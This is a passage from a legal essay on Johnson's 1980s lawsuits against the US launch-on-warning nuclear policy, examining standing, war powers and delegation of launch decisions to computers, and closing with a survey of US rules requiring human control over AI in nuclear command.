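Johnson had also pointed to his "computer expertise", but Beezer called it irrelevant because knowing more about a danger does not put a person at greater risk. He quoted *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that a conservation group's long interest in a problem did not entitle it to sue.

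On this point Beezer's opinion conflicts with the radio tower ruling, which he cited in the same paragraph. The judges in that case had refused to apply the same sentence from *Sierra Club* because they said it governed only suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, a law for challenging agency decisions, not suits under the general statute that lets federal courts hear constitutional claims. Johnson had sued under the general statute. The inconsistency probably did not affect the result, because Johnson needed a personal stake under either law and his expertise did not give him one.

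Beezer concluded that, because Johnson lacked standing, the judges "need not address" whether his challenge raised a political question. They affirmed the dismissal without adopting or rejecting the trial court's reason for it, so it would be wrong to say that the case was finally dismissed as a political question.

### The power cases Johnson relied on

Johnson's lawyers argued that launch on warning increased the threat of nuclear retaliation, and that the threat itself was an injury. They cited two cases about electric power.

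The more important case was *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1978. Congress had capped the compensation that the nuclear industry would have to pay after a reactor accident. People who lived near Duke Power's reactor sites argued that the cap violated the Fifth Amendment, because they might never recover their full losses after a serious accident. Johnson's Fifth Amendment claim closely resembled theirs. The Court upheld the cap but agreed that the neighbours had standing to sue. According to an article in the Environmental Law Reporter (1978), only the finding of standing was legally significant.

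However, the Court based standing on the effects of the reactors' normal operation, not on the risk of an accident. The trial judge had found that Duke Power would probably not complete the reactors without the cap. Once running, they would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation into the surrounding area. Beezer relied on this distinction, writing that the Court had found injury in "immediate" harms to the neighbours' surroundings, not in uncertain or hypothetical ones.

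One justice in *Duke Power* would have refused standing altogether. He wrote that no such accident had ever happened and that it was "sheer speculation that one will ever occur". Within a year a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down, but it did not release a dangerous amount of radiation.

*Duke Power* also suggested a possible route to standing that Johnson did not take. The neighbours' complaint was about compensation, but they had standing because of warm water and radiation. The injury that gives a plaintiff standing can therefore differ from the injury that the lawsuit is about. Someone living beside a warning radar might have complained of its emissions and then challenged launch on warning. But that person would have had to show that the radar existed only because of launch on warning, and the Pentagon needed warning radars anyway to get its bombers off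 the ground in time.

The second case, *Forelaws on Board v. Johnson* (1984), involved a different Johnson. An environmental group sued the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity in the Pacific Northwest, for offering long-term power contracts without studying their environmental effects. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Forelaws on Bd. v. Johnson* (1984), the group had standing because some of its members used Bonneville's power. The court held that the agency should have done the study, but left the contracts in place. Beezer pointed out that the plaintiff lived in a specific region and bought electricity there, and he found nothing similar in Johnson's case against Weinberger.

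### The neighbours of the radio towers

The radio tower case was much closer to Johnson's. The Air Force was building the Ground Wave Emergency Network (GWEN), a chain of 300-foot towers to carry orders to the nuclear forces during and after a nuclear war. Residents' groups in Oregon and California sued together with Lane County, Oregon. They argued that the network made nuclear war more likely and that its towers would become priority targets, so the Air Force should have considered the effects of a nuclear war in its environmental studies.

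The Ninth Circuit found that the No GWEN Alliance had standing. Its members hiked, fished and watched birds where the Air Force planned to build. Many lived in areas that would suffer environmentally "in the event the GWEN system was put to use". The network's main use would be in a nuclear war, so the injury the judges accepted was partly the one Johnson feared. The Air Force objected that many other people would suffer the same injury, but the judges replied that the Supreme Court had already rejected that argument.

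The judges also held that the case did not raise a political question. The residents were asking the court to decide only whether the Air Force had followed the National Environmental Policy Act, not whether the towers were wise, and the judges found no exception in that law for national defence.

The residents then lost on the substance of their claim. They had admitted that the increased chance of war was speculative, and the judges called the link between the towers and a nuclear war "too attenuated" to require study. The judges relied on an earlier case in which the Army did not have to describe what would happen if an earthquake destroyed a dam, because everyone knew the result would be catastrophic and describing it in detail "would serve no useful purpose".

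Both the residents and Johnson failed because they could not show that a military system made nuclear war more likely. The residents were allowed to sue but lost under the environmental law, while Johnson's case was dismissed before any judge considered his constitutional claims.

| Case | Harm alleged | Standing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Duke Power* (1978) | Warmer lakes and low-level radiation near reactors | Yes | Plaintiffs lost; the compensation cap stood |
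| *Forelaws* (1984) | Effects of power contracts on the region's electricity users | Yes | The agency should have done a study, but the contracts stood |
| *No GWEN* (1988) | Damage to places where members lived or spent time | Yes | Plaintiffs lost; no need to study the effects of nuclear war |
| *Johnson* (1988) | Greater risk of nuclear retaliation | No | Dismissed; constitutional claims undecided |

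Part of the difference was how the plaintiffs described themselves. The No GWEN Alliance named activities and places, while Johnson was a California resident worried about a war. If he had lived next to a Minuteman silo in Montana, he could have alleged he was in more danger than most Americans. That would have helped him answer the objection that everyone shared the harm, but he would still have had to show that launch on warning raised the risk.

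### The third suit

Johnson went back to court on 1 May 1989. This time he sued the Strategic Air Command's chain of command, from its commander-in-chief, General John Chain, down to the crews who would launch the Minuteman and MX missiles. He wrote in the RISKS Digest that June that CPSR's board had endorsed the suit.

In the third suit, he also changed his target from a national policy to the crews' standing orders to launch on any message with valid codes. The Secretary of Defense could say that launch on warning was only an option, but the Air Force could hardly deny that its crews had such orders.

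The new approach made it easier for Johnson to meet one part of the standing test, tracing the feared injury to the people he was suing, because a launch crew's actions are much more directly connected to a nuclear war than a policymaker's. It did not help him show the injury itself, because in every suit he was complaining about a war that had not happened.

Chain's lawyer focused on that weakness, arguing that the injury was speculative even with a "high risk". The lawyer added that Johnson had at most made a "general assertion that some government officials may act in a manner contrary to law".

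The argument followed naturally from Beezer's opinion of the year before, but taken literally it would make even a 99% chance of death next week too speculative to support a complaint. At some point the size of the risk has to count. The lawyer's better point was that Johnson had only asserted that the risk was high.

In the same message, Johnson complained about GWEN, the network that the Oregon residents had tried to stop. The Air Force had almost finished the first 56 stations for sending launch orders to SAC's units. Relations with Moscow were improving, and Johnson asked whether the United States had to cut SAC's response time "from over to under a minute".

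The outcome of the third suit is unclear because no published ruling or later account of it has turned up. The court's docket or newspapers from 1989 and 1990 probably record it. If Johnson filed in California again, the trial judge had to follow Beezer's opinion and most likely dismissed the suit.

### Can a raised risk be an injury?

Courts sometimes treat a risk as an injury, though the Supreme Court has been inconsistent about how large or certain the risk must be. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Five justices found that Massachusetts had standing. Rising seas had already begun to take its coastline, and the majority thought the risk of catastrophic harm was real, even if remote. The majority also found it sufficient that regulation would reduce the risk somewhat.

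That reasoning would have helped Johnson, but Massachusetts had advantages that he lacked. The damage had started, so only its future extent was uncertain. Congress had given people a right to challenge the agency's decision, and the majority gave weight to Massachusetts's status as a state defending its own territory.

Six years later, another five-justice majority took a much stricter view in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls with people abroad under a new surveillance law. The majority said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending," not just possible. It counted five things that would have to happen before the government intercepted the plaintiffs' calls, and considered that chain of events too speculative.

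Secrecy was also a problem for the plaintiffs in both cases. The war plan that would have supported Johnson's allegations was classified, and the *Clapper* plaintiffs could not show whom the government was monitoring. The majority in *Clapper* held that they still had to prove their injury. Four months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed far more surveillance than the public had known about.

The Supreme Court continued to accept some risks of future harm as a basis for standing. In a footnote in *Clapper*, it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and it repeated that alternative in 2014. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about credit files that wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists, the majority said that a risk that never came about could not support a claim for damages, but that someone exposed to a sufficiently imminent and substantial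 risk could ask a court to prevent the harm. Johnson wanted a declaration about the future and no money, so this distinction would have favored him.

He would still have needed to show that the risk was substantial, though a small probability can be enough if there is good evidence for it. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington heard an environmental group's challenge to a rule that allowed some continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The industry estimated that the rule raised each person's lifetime chance of developing skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, and the court inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. Even using the industry's figure, the chance that at least one member would get cancer because of the rule was about 92%.

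Johnson's risk may have been much larger. If launch on warning carried a 1% chance of accidental war over a decade, the lower of the two illustrative figures given earlier, that would be 2,000 times the skin cancer risk. But adding plaintiffs would not have helped him. Skin cancers occur separately, so a large enough group will almost certainly include a victim, whereas a nuclear war would harm a huge number of people at once or not happen at all. With half a million co-plaintiffs, the chance of any of them being harmed would still be about 1%.

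This way of counting makes it easier to sue over many small, separate harms than over one enormous shared harm. That is hard to justify from the plaintiff's point of view, because a 1% chance of being killed is just as serious if the neighbours would die too. But the judges in the pesticide case had scientists' estimates, while Johnson had no such estimates.

Beezer could perhaps have let the case continue so that Johnson could look for evidence. In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), law students argued that higher railway freight charges would discourage recycling and so increase litter in the parks they used. The U.S. Supreme Court let them sue because it could not rule out, from the complaint alone, that they could prove this. Johnson's case was at the same stage, and his chain of events was no stranger than theirs. But the Court has since treated *SCRAP* as close to the outer limit of standing,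 and most of the evidence Johnson needed was secret.

### If the danger is to everyone

Beezer's other ground, that everyone shared the danger, is weaker. *SCRAP* also established that a court should not deny standing "because many people suffer the same injury". In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court explained that widely shared complaints usually fail because they are abstract, like a citizen's wish for the government to obey the law. A concrete harm can still support standing when many people suffer it, as when a factory poisons a town. Death in a nuclear war would also be a concrete harm.

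Johnson's separation-of-powers argument is much closer to an abstract complaint than his claim of physical danger is. Every citizen has the same interest in Congress keeping its power to declare war, and nobody can sue on that interest alone. Johnson therefore needed the physical danger to have standing. Beezer combined two problems when he called the injury both hypothetical and pervasively shared. If Johnson had proved a substantial risk, the number of other people facing it should not have mattered.

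An earlier court had gone further than Beezer. In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1960), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the chemist Linus Pauling and others lacked standing to sue to stop American nuclear tests because they shared the alleged injury with "all mankind". Fallout from tests was a physical effect that was already occurring, so *Pauling* is harder to reconcile with *SCRAP* and *Massachusetts* than Beezer's ruling is.

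In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that candidates have standing to challenge the rules for counting votes in their elections. Three candidates had challenged the way Illinois counted postal ballots that arrived after election day. A lower court had found that one of them, the Republican congressman Mike Bost, suffered no clear harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Lawmaker Prevails in Supreme Court Ballot Law Challenge* (2026). The justices reversed that ruling in January by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that candidates have a concrete interest in the counting rules "regardless whether those rules harm their electoral prospects". Justice Jackson objected that this let candidates sue before any harm could be proved, as GBH's *Candidates have legal standing to challenge election laws, the Supreme Court rules* (2026)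 reported.

*Bost* would help Johnson little. The candidates could sue without showing that the rules would probably cost them votes, because a candidate's position differs from an ordinary voter's. Johnson had no comparable role in the decision to launch.

A 2024 Supreme Court ruling, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, counts more directly against Johnson. Doctors who opposed abortion challenged the government's decision to make an abortion pill easier to obtain. All nine justices held that the doctors lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor used the drug. Their medical knowledge did not give them a personal stake, just as Johnson's knowledge of computers had not given him one. The doctors suggested that if they could not sue, perhaps nobody could. The Court answered that this was not a reason to let them sue, and that some disputes belong in the political process.

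That answer is less satisfactory for accidental nuclear war than for most disputes. A patient hurt by the drug might have been able to sue later, but if Johnson had to wait until an injury had clearly happened or was certainly impending, he might have had only about half an hour to sue, too little time for a court to act.

Judges still use Beezer's opinion to dismiss claims about nuclear risk. When the Marshall Islands sued over American disarmament promises, it alleged that it remained exposed to the danger of existing nuclear arsenals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this as a "generalized and speculative fear" in *The Republic of the Marshall Islands v. The United States of America* (2015), citing *Johnson*. On appeal, in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017), the Ninth Circuit left Beezer's ruling as it was. The judges declined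 to decide whether the danger was an injury and said that a court could not have remedied it anyway.

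## Would the constitutional argument have succeeded?

Johnson's argument would probably have failed in the form he gave it. His best point was the narrow one that a President who fired missiles at a country that had not attacked would be starting a war, a decision the Constitution leaves to Congress. It was much harder to turn that point into a ruling against procedures nobody had ever used. His other claim, that launch on warning took away the President's power of command, would have been strong if the American system had fired missiles by itself, but it did not.

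### Declaring war and repelling attacks

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power "To declare War", where an earlier draft said "make war". James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed the change at the Constitutional Convention in 1787, partly so that a President could still respond to a sudden attack. Roger Sherman, another delegate, said the executive should be able "to repel and not to commence war". The R Street Institute (2019), a think tank, quotes similar assurances from the state ratifying conventions. In Pennsylvania, James Wilson promised that it would "not be in the power of a single man" to bring the distress of war on the country.

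The leading case on sudden attacks is the Supreme Court's *Prize Cases*, from 1863. After Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports without waiting for Congress, which was not in session. The navy seized ships under the blockade, and their owners argued that the seizures were unlawful without a declared war. Five of the nine justices sided with Lincoln. Justice Grier wrote for the majority that a President "has no power to initiate or declare a war", but that if a foreign country invades, he is "bound to resist force by force" without waiting for Congress. The other four argued in *The Prize Cases (1863), Dissenting Opinion* that a civil war could exist only by an act of Congress, but they thought existing laws let a President fight back in an emergency.

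If a warning of Soviet missiles were true, Grier's opinion would support a President who launched before they landed, because the Soviet Union would already have started the war. If the warning were false, there would be no force to resist, and the United States would be starting the war.

The government could reply that a President's authority depends on what he reasonably believes, not on what later turns out to be true. Grier wrote that the President must decide whether armed resistance amounts to a war and "what degree of force the crisis demands". *Martin v. Mott* (1827) went further, holding that the President alone decides whether the danger of invasion is great enough to call out the militia. But calling out the militia is reversible, unlike a missile launch. And nobody in 1863 doubted that the Confederates had an army, so the justices were deferring to Lincoln's view of what to call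 a visible conflict and how to fight it, not to a report that a conflict existed.

An honest mistake by a President might therefore be excusable, but that would not make it lawful to adopt a procedure likely to produce such mistakes. Similarly, a police officer who shoots someone in the reasonable but mistaken belief that the person is armed may have a good defence, but a police force could not use that defence to justify a policy of shooting whenever an unreliable alarm went off.

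One of the appeal judges raised the same problem in July 1985 with a hypothetical about Pearl Harbor. According to the Ninth Circuit transcript, he asked John Penrose, the government's lawyer, to imagine a large force of foreign planes, identified as bombers, over American soil in about 1940, at a time of great tension. The judge asked whether the President would have to let the bombs fall and convene Congress before sending up fighters. Penrose said no. He also said the Constitution would not stop the President from destroying the foreign airfield the bombers had come from.

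The judge then explained that Johnson's case differed because a machine's mistake, which no one would have time to correct, might make the country respond to a "nonattack". "In short, we'll start the war rather than defend ourselves," he said. But he seemed to doubt that the Constitution prohibited the government from building such a system if Congress paid for it.

The hypothetical helped the government by showing that a President need not wait for an explosion, which was the cut-off in Johnson's second complaint. But the judge avoided the main difficulty by assuming that someone had identified the bombers. A fighter pilot can also look at a plane before shooting at it. In the real attack of 1941, the mistake was the opposite of a false alarm. Army radar operators in Hawaii detected the Japanese planes, but an officer assumed they were American bombers.

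### The debate over first use

Lawyers were then arguing about a related question, whether a President could use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, had started the argument with "Presidential First Use Is Unlawful", an article in Foreign Policy in September 1984. He was thinking of a war in Europe that NATO was losing. He thought the first nuclear weapon would turn a limited conflict into a general war that could destroy the United States, and that only Congress could make that decision. He proposed a law forbidding first use in an undeclared war abroad unless a committee of congressional leaders agreed.

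In November 1985, four months after Johnson's hearing, Stone's group and an association of lawyers held a conference on the proposal in Virginia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) contains an edited transcript. The chairman, Peter Raven-Hansen of George Washington University, edited a book that grew out of the conference, *First Use of Nuclear Weapons: Under the Constitution, Who Decides?* (1987).

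Much of the conference was about the committee. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court had struck down a procedure that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision. Just Security counts the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending forces into combat, among the statutes whose veto provisions that ruling covered. Stephen Carter of Yale objected that 14 members of Congress were not Congress. William Banks of Syracuse answered that the committee would only lift a restriction at the President's request. This debate doesn't help with launch on warning, because a committee could hardly meet and vote while missiles were in flight.

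Stone did not think his argument covered Johnson's case. He told the conference that he considered a launch on warning a form of "second" use, because "nuclear war is already being thrust upon us". Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations, who gave the opening address, thought there was nearly a consensus that a President could respond on his own authority to "clear warning" of incoming missiles. The reformers most worried about one person's power to start a nuclear war had therefore conceded that a President could do what Johnson was suing to prevent.

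But both men assumed that the warning was true. If it was false, nobody had forced a war on the United States, and the launch would be a first use in peacetime. The case for requiring Congress's approval would then be clearer than in the European war Stone had in mind. Even John Norton Moore of the University of Virginia, who defended the President's powers throughout the conference, said that a President had no authority to order a general strike on the Soviet Union in peacetime. He made an exception for some attacks meant to forestall an enemy's. A mistaken launch would resemble the strike Moore ruled out, although the President would believe it was lawful.

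The speakers also disagreed about how much force "repelling" an attack allows. Allan Ides of Loyola Law School thought the power existed to preserve the situation until Congress could decide whether to fight a full-scale war. Moore thought it covered whatever force an effective defence required. Firing Minuteman missiles would not stop warheads already on their way, so on Ides's view even retaliation for a real attack might need further justification, though Johnson had not challenged retaliation after a confirmed strike. The *Prize Cases* fit either view, because Lincoln's blockade went well beyond returning fire but Congress approved it within months.

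Later writers mostly continued the wider debate over war powers. In *To Declare War*, Sidak discusses a 1990 brief by eleven law professors supporting 54 members of Congress who sued to stop President Bush from attacking Iraq without congressional approval. The professors argued that only Congress could declare war and that judges were competent to decide what counted as a war. By contrast, the legal scholar Douglas Kmiec (2002) told a Senate committee after the September 11 attacks that a President's duty of self-defence did not depend on a declaration of war. Johnson could have accepted both positions, since neither settles what a President may do in response to a false warning of attack.

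### From a risk of war to a lost power

Even if a court had agreed that only Congress could authorise a launch at a country that had not attacked, Johnson would still have had to show that the chance of such a launch violated the Constitution before one happened. In his 1984 complaint, he treated the probability of accidental war as itself a surrender of Congress's power.

That step was hard to defend because Presidents often take risks that could lead to war. Frye reminded the conference of an American U-2 spy plane that strayed over Soviet territory during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, went white and shouted that this meant war. Few people would say that Kennedy had taken Congress's power by allowing spy flights, even though one might have accidentally caused a nuclear war.

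Johnson could have answered that a stray plane would lead to war only if the Soviet Union decided to fight over it, whereas American missiles launched on a false alert would start the war before anyone else had a decision to make. This difference makes his claim more than a general objection to dangerous policies, but a court would still have had to decide how much risk was too much.

Johnson might have done better to leave probability out of his argument. He could have asked for a declaration that no President may order a nuclear launch in peacetime on sensor reports alone unless Congress has authorised it. But he would have had to show that such orders existed.

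### Could Congress approve it, and had it?

Penrose made two arguments that Congress had already given its approval. One was that the War Powers Resolution allowed a President to commit forces for a limited period before Congress had to act. When a judge asked whether launching nuclear missiles would be a limited military action, Penrose said it would be limited in time, and the judge replied that it "would be very limited in time for everyone."

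The law gave Penrose less support than he suggested. Its statement of the President's powers lists three grounds for sending forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, specific authority from Congress, and an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. A false alert is none of these. Presidents have disputed that the list limits them, but it does not give them any new power.

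His other argument was that funding amounted to approval. The judge's flat denial was too sweeping for constitutional law in general but close to the War Powers Resolution, under which nobody may infer authority for hostilities from a spending bill unless the bill specifically grants it. The Justice Department argued in 2000 that a later Congress could still approve hostilities through spending, and that Congress had done so for the bombing of Kosovo. But the Kosovo money was for a military operation already in progress, while money for warning satellites is useful whether or not anyone plans to launch on warning.

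Some of the lawyers at the 1985 conference gave more weight to spending as evidence of Congress's approval. Paul Warnke, a former arms control negotiator, thought Congress had accepted the first use of battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe, because it had authorised the weapons and knew that many were near the front line. Ides agreed, but found no similar record of Congress accepting a first strike on the Soviet Union. Launch on warning falls between these two cases, since Congress knew of the option in general but few members can have known the plan. Raven-Hansen said that courts look for a consistent practice that Congress knew about and had a chance to oppose. There was no such practice here, because no President had launched on warning.

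Congress could have settled the claim about declaring war by passing a law, as Johnson's lawyer, Brisson, conceded. The *Prize Cases* support her concession. Congress passed an act in 1861 approving Lincoln's orders, and the Supreme Court said the act would have cured any defect in them. Approval after a nuclear launch would be of little use, so Congress would have to pass a law on launch on warning before any launch.

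That raises the question of whether Congress can delegate its power to start a war. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* quotes Chief Justice Marshall's rule from 1825 that Congress may not delegate powers that are "strictly and exclusively legislative", though courts have rarely enforced it. *Delegating War Powers* (2024) surveys how Congress has delegated its war powers, and finds that history does not show them to be especially easy or uniquely impossible to delegate. A law that let the President launch if he determined that a nuclear attack was under way would probably be valid, but one that let him launch whenever a computer reported an attack would be more doubtful, because it would not require anyone to determine that an attack was under way.

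### Can a President hand the decision to a machine?

The President's role as Commander in Chief does not require him to give every order himself. Moore told the conference that the framers had debated whether a President should lead troops in person or leave most of that work to generals. Automatic operation also does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. A naval mine, for example, explodes without anyone deciding that it should hit a particular ship.

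Johnson therefore had to explain why a nuclear launch in peacetime was different. His best argument would have relied on the exception for sudden attacks. A President may act without Congress in an emergency because someone has to judge immediately whether the country is under attack and how to respond. If nobody makes that judgement, the reason for letting the President act alone no longer applies.

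Launch on warning would be an unlawful delegation if, as one judge understood Johnson's theory, a computer made the choice and no person did. A general acting for the President can question the evidence and refuse to act, and the President can dismiss him afterwards, whereas a computer that compares signals with stored patterns can do only what its programmers foresaw. Brisson argued that even Congress could not permit such a delegation. She may have been right, because the separation of powers does not exist only for the benefit of the branch that gives something up. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Presidents cancel individual items of spending, although Congress had willingly given them that power.

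A defender of launch on warning could answer that the President, not the computer, made the decision when he approved the procedure. Conditional decisions are common in law and war. In 1813 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make a trade ban depend on a fact that the President would announce later. A President who orders his forces to fire if the enemy crosses a certain line has used his power of command.

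This answer weakens Johnson's claim about the President but strengthens his claim about Congress. The same judge said that implementing the capability would be "in itself a decision to engage in nuclear combat" if something went wrong. If approving the procedure was the real decision, the President made it in peacetime, without Congress's consent, when he had plenty of time to consult it. The emergency exception cannot easily cover a decision made years before any emergency.

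The wording of the condition matters too. An order to launch if the Soviet Union attacks concerns defence, but an order to launch if the sensors report an attack also covers false reports, and a President who approves it has accepted that he may start a war. The government would say that sensor reports are only evidence of an attack and that every commander relies on evidence. That argument is persuasive if officers can check the evidence before anyone fires, but much less so if the order takes effect automatically.

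Johnson's argument is weakest in law in the version closest to the historical record, in which the President gives the order himself but has too little time and information to judge the warning. That version may still be the most worrying in practice. Courts normally look at whether the right official made a decision, not at how well he thought about it. Two Supreme Court rulings about the Secretary of Agriculture, both called *Morgan*, show the difficulty. In 1936, in a dispute over livestock market fees, the Court said that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary could not sign an order without considering the evidence. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not question him about how he had reached his decision.

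The *Morgan* cases were about a hearing that a statute required, and no statute requires a President to hold one before responding to an attack. A judge would be even more reluctant to say that eight minutes was too short for a President to exercise command but that 20 was enough. Presidents also depend on other people's information for almost everything they decide. Johnson would have needed evidence that the President could not realistically refuse to launch, for example because the procedure treated silence as consent or launched the missiles unless he stopped it. The declassified record contains no such evidence.

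### The argument from deterrence

The government's practical argument was based on deterrence. Penrose told the judges that a missile from a submarine off the coast might hit Washington in three minutes, "maybe 90 seconds next year". He said that under Johnson's theory, the Constitution would prevent Congress and the President from working together on any system that might make an enemy fear retaliation for such an attack. He exaggerated, since American submarines and surviving bombers could still retaliate after the first explosions. But he was right about how far Johnson's claim about the President went.

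The Defense Department made a similar argument against Stone's proposal. Its general counsel, Chapman Cox, wrote to Stone that an extra procedure before first use would threaten NATO's ability to deter the Soviet Union. Frye told the conference that this was a prediction about Soviet behaviour, not a statement of constitutional law. *Chadha* supports Frye, because the Court held that efficiency could not save a procedure that violated the Constitution.

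Deterrence also does not fully answer the claim about Congress. If launch on warning prevented more Soviet attacks than it caused accidental launches, it would make nuclear war less likely overall, which is a strong reason to adopt it. But a mistaken American launch would take away Congress's power to decide whether the United States starts a war, which a Soviet attack would not do. Congress could have voted for the policy if it was worth the risk.

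### The Fifth Amendment and the UN Charter

Johnson's remaining claims were weaker. He claimed under the Fifth Amendment that he would lose life and property without due process or compensation. One objection was that the government had not yet taken anything from him, and that in a nuclear war Soviet missiles would do the damage. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 1952 that the government owed oil companies nothing for depots in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep the Japanese from using them.

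The emphasis on accidents caused another problem. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), a prisoner sued after slipping on a pillow that a jailer had left on the stairs. The Supreme Court held that an official's mere carelessness does not "deprive" anyone of anything in the constitutional sense. A computer error looks more like carelessness than a deliberate deprivation. Johnson could have argued that adopting a system known to make errors was deliberate, and the Court left open whether recklessness might be enough. But he would then have had to prove, again, how large the risk was.

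Johnson based his claim under the United Nations Charter on the duty to settle disputes peacefully, but a false alert is not really a dispute. He would have had a better argument from Article 2(4), which forbids the threat or use of force, together with Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, a computer's report of an attack does not meet that condition. The General Assembly went further in 1961, voting 55 to 20, with 26 abstentions, to declare any use of nuclear weapons a violation of the Charter. Such resolutions do not bind American courts, and any claim under the Charter would probably have failed for lack of implementing legislation, as the Marshall Islands' treaty claim later did.

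## What law now limits automated nuclear launch decisions, and who could enforce it?

No American statute flatly forbids the military from letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. Since Johnson's suits, US officials have promised to keep people involved, Congress has written a similar policy into law, and senators have drafted an outright ban that was still a proposal in October 2026. Nearly all of these rules concern artificial intelligence (AI) and who makes or carries out the launch decision. Johnson's complaint was about ordinary computers and the few minutes available for a person to question them, so most of the rules would not have helped him.

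| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Human control it calls for | Could a private person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Executive policy, possibly out of date | The Pentagon, until the executive changes it | A person "in the loop" when informing and executing a President's decision | No |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, 2023 | Lapsed | Nobody; it would have restricted federal spending | "Meaningful human control" | No |
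| US-China statement, November 2024 | Political commitment | Neither government, legally | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | In force | States US policy without ordering anyone to act | "Positive human actions" in executing a President's decision | Almost certainly not |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Adopted as a recommendation | No state | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | No |
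| Senate draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 | Through committee only by mid-October 2026 | Would bind the Secretary of Defense | No AI in the decision to launch | Perhaps, if the person had standing |

### American policy and statutes

The broadest promise is in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. The Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons, as quoted by the news site ExecutiveGov. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning system, which would alert a President to an attack. But an administration can abandon a posture review without asking Congress. The Trump administration decided against a full review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*. The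 Pentagon's internal strategy review is still under way, and it is unclear whether the 2022 promise stands.

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House tried to put part of that promise into law. Their Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". It would also have covered systems that select nuclear targets, according to AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws. The bill defined meaningful control as human control over choosing and engaging targets and over the time, place and manner of use. The House version had 25 co-sponsors, five of them Republicans, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. Neither chamber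 passed it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

In December 2024, Congress adopted a weaker provision, section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the main sentence, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three safeguards: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

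Section 1638 would be hard to enforce. Its title, as given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a provision that expresses an opinion. The sentence on safeguards is a statement of policy, which carries a little more weight, but "should" does not create a duty. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to let people with disabilities enforce a statutory list of their rights because it read the list as a statement of Congress's preferences. A judge would probably treat section 1638 the same way.

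The fiscal 2026 act seems to have added little on this subject. The Institute for Law & AI listed five of the act's AI provisions as particularly important, including a steering committee on future AI and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, but none of the five is about nuclear command.

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 act that would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the draft, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would apply the ban to the Secretary of Defense "except as may be provided in another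 statute", so another law could still allow the use.

The draft has moved slowly. In July the Senate withdrew a motion to take it up (BillTrack50, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the act, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A House subcommittee's draft had included a section updating policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, according to the text published by the House Armed Services Committee. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging Congress to limit military AI in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

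If Congress enacted the Senate's wording, judges would have a statutory rule to apply, which Johnson could not offer them. *Zivotofsky* suggests that courts should be willing to decide whether an official has broken such a rule. They could do so without estimating the probability of an accidental war. A private person would probably have to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. That Act does not cover the President or "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", but it could cover the Secretary's decision in peacetime to install a prohibited system.

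### International commitments

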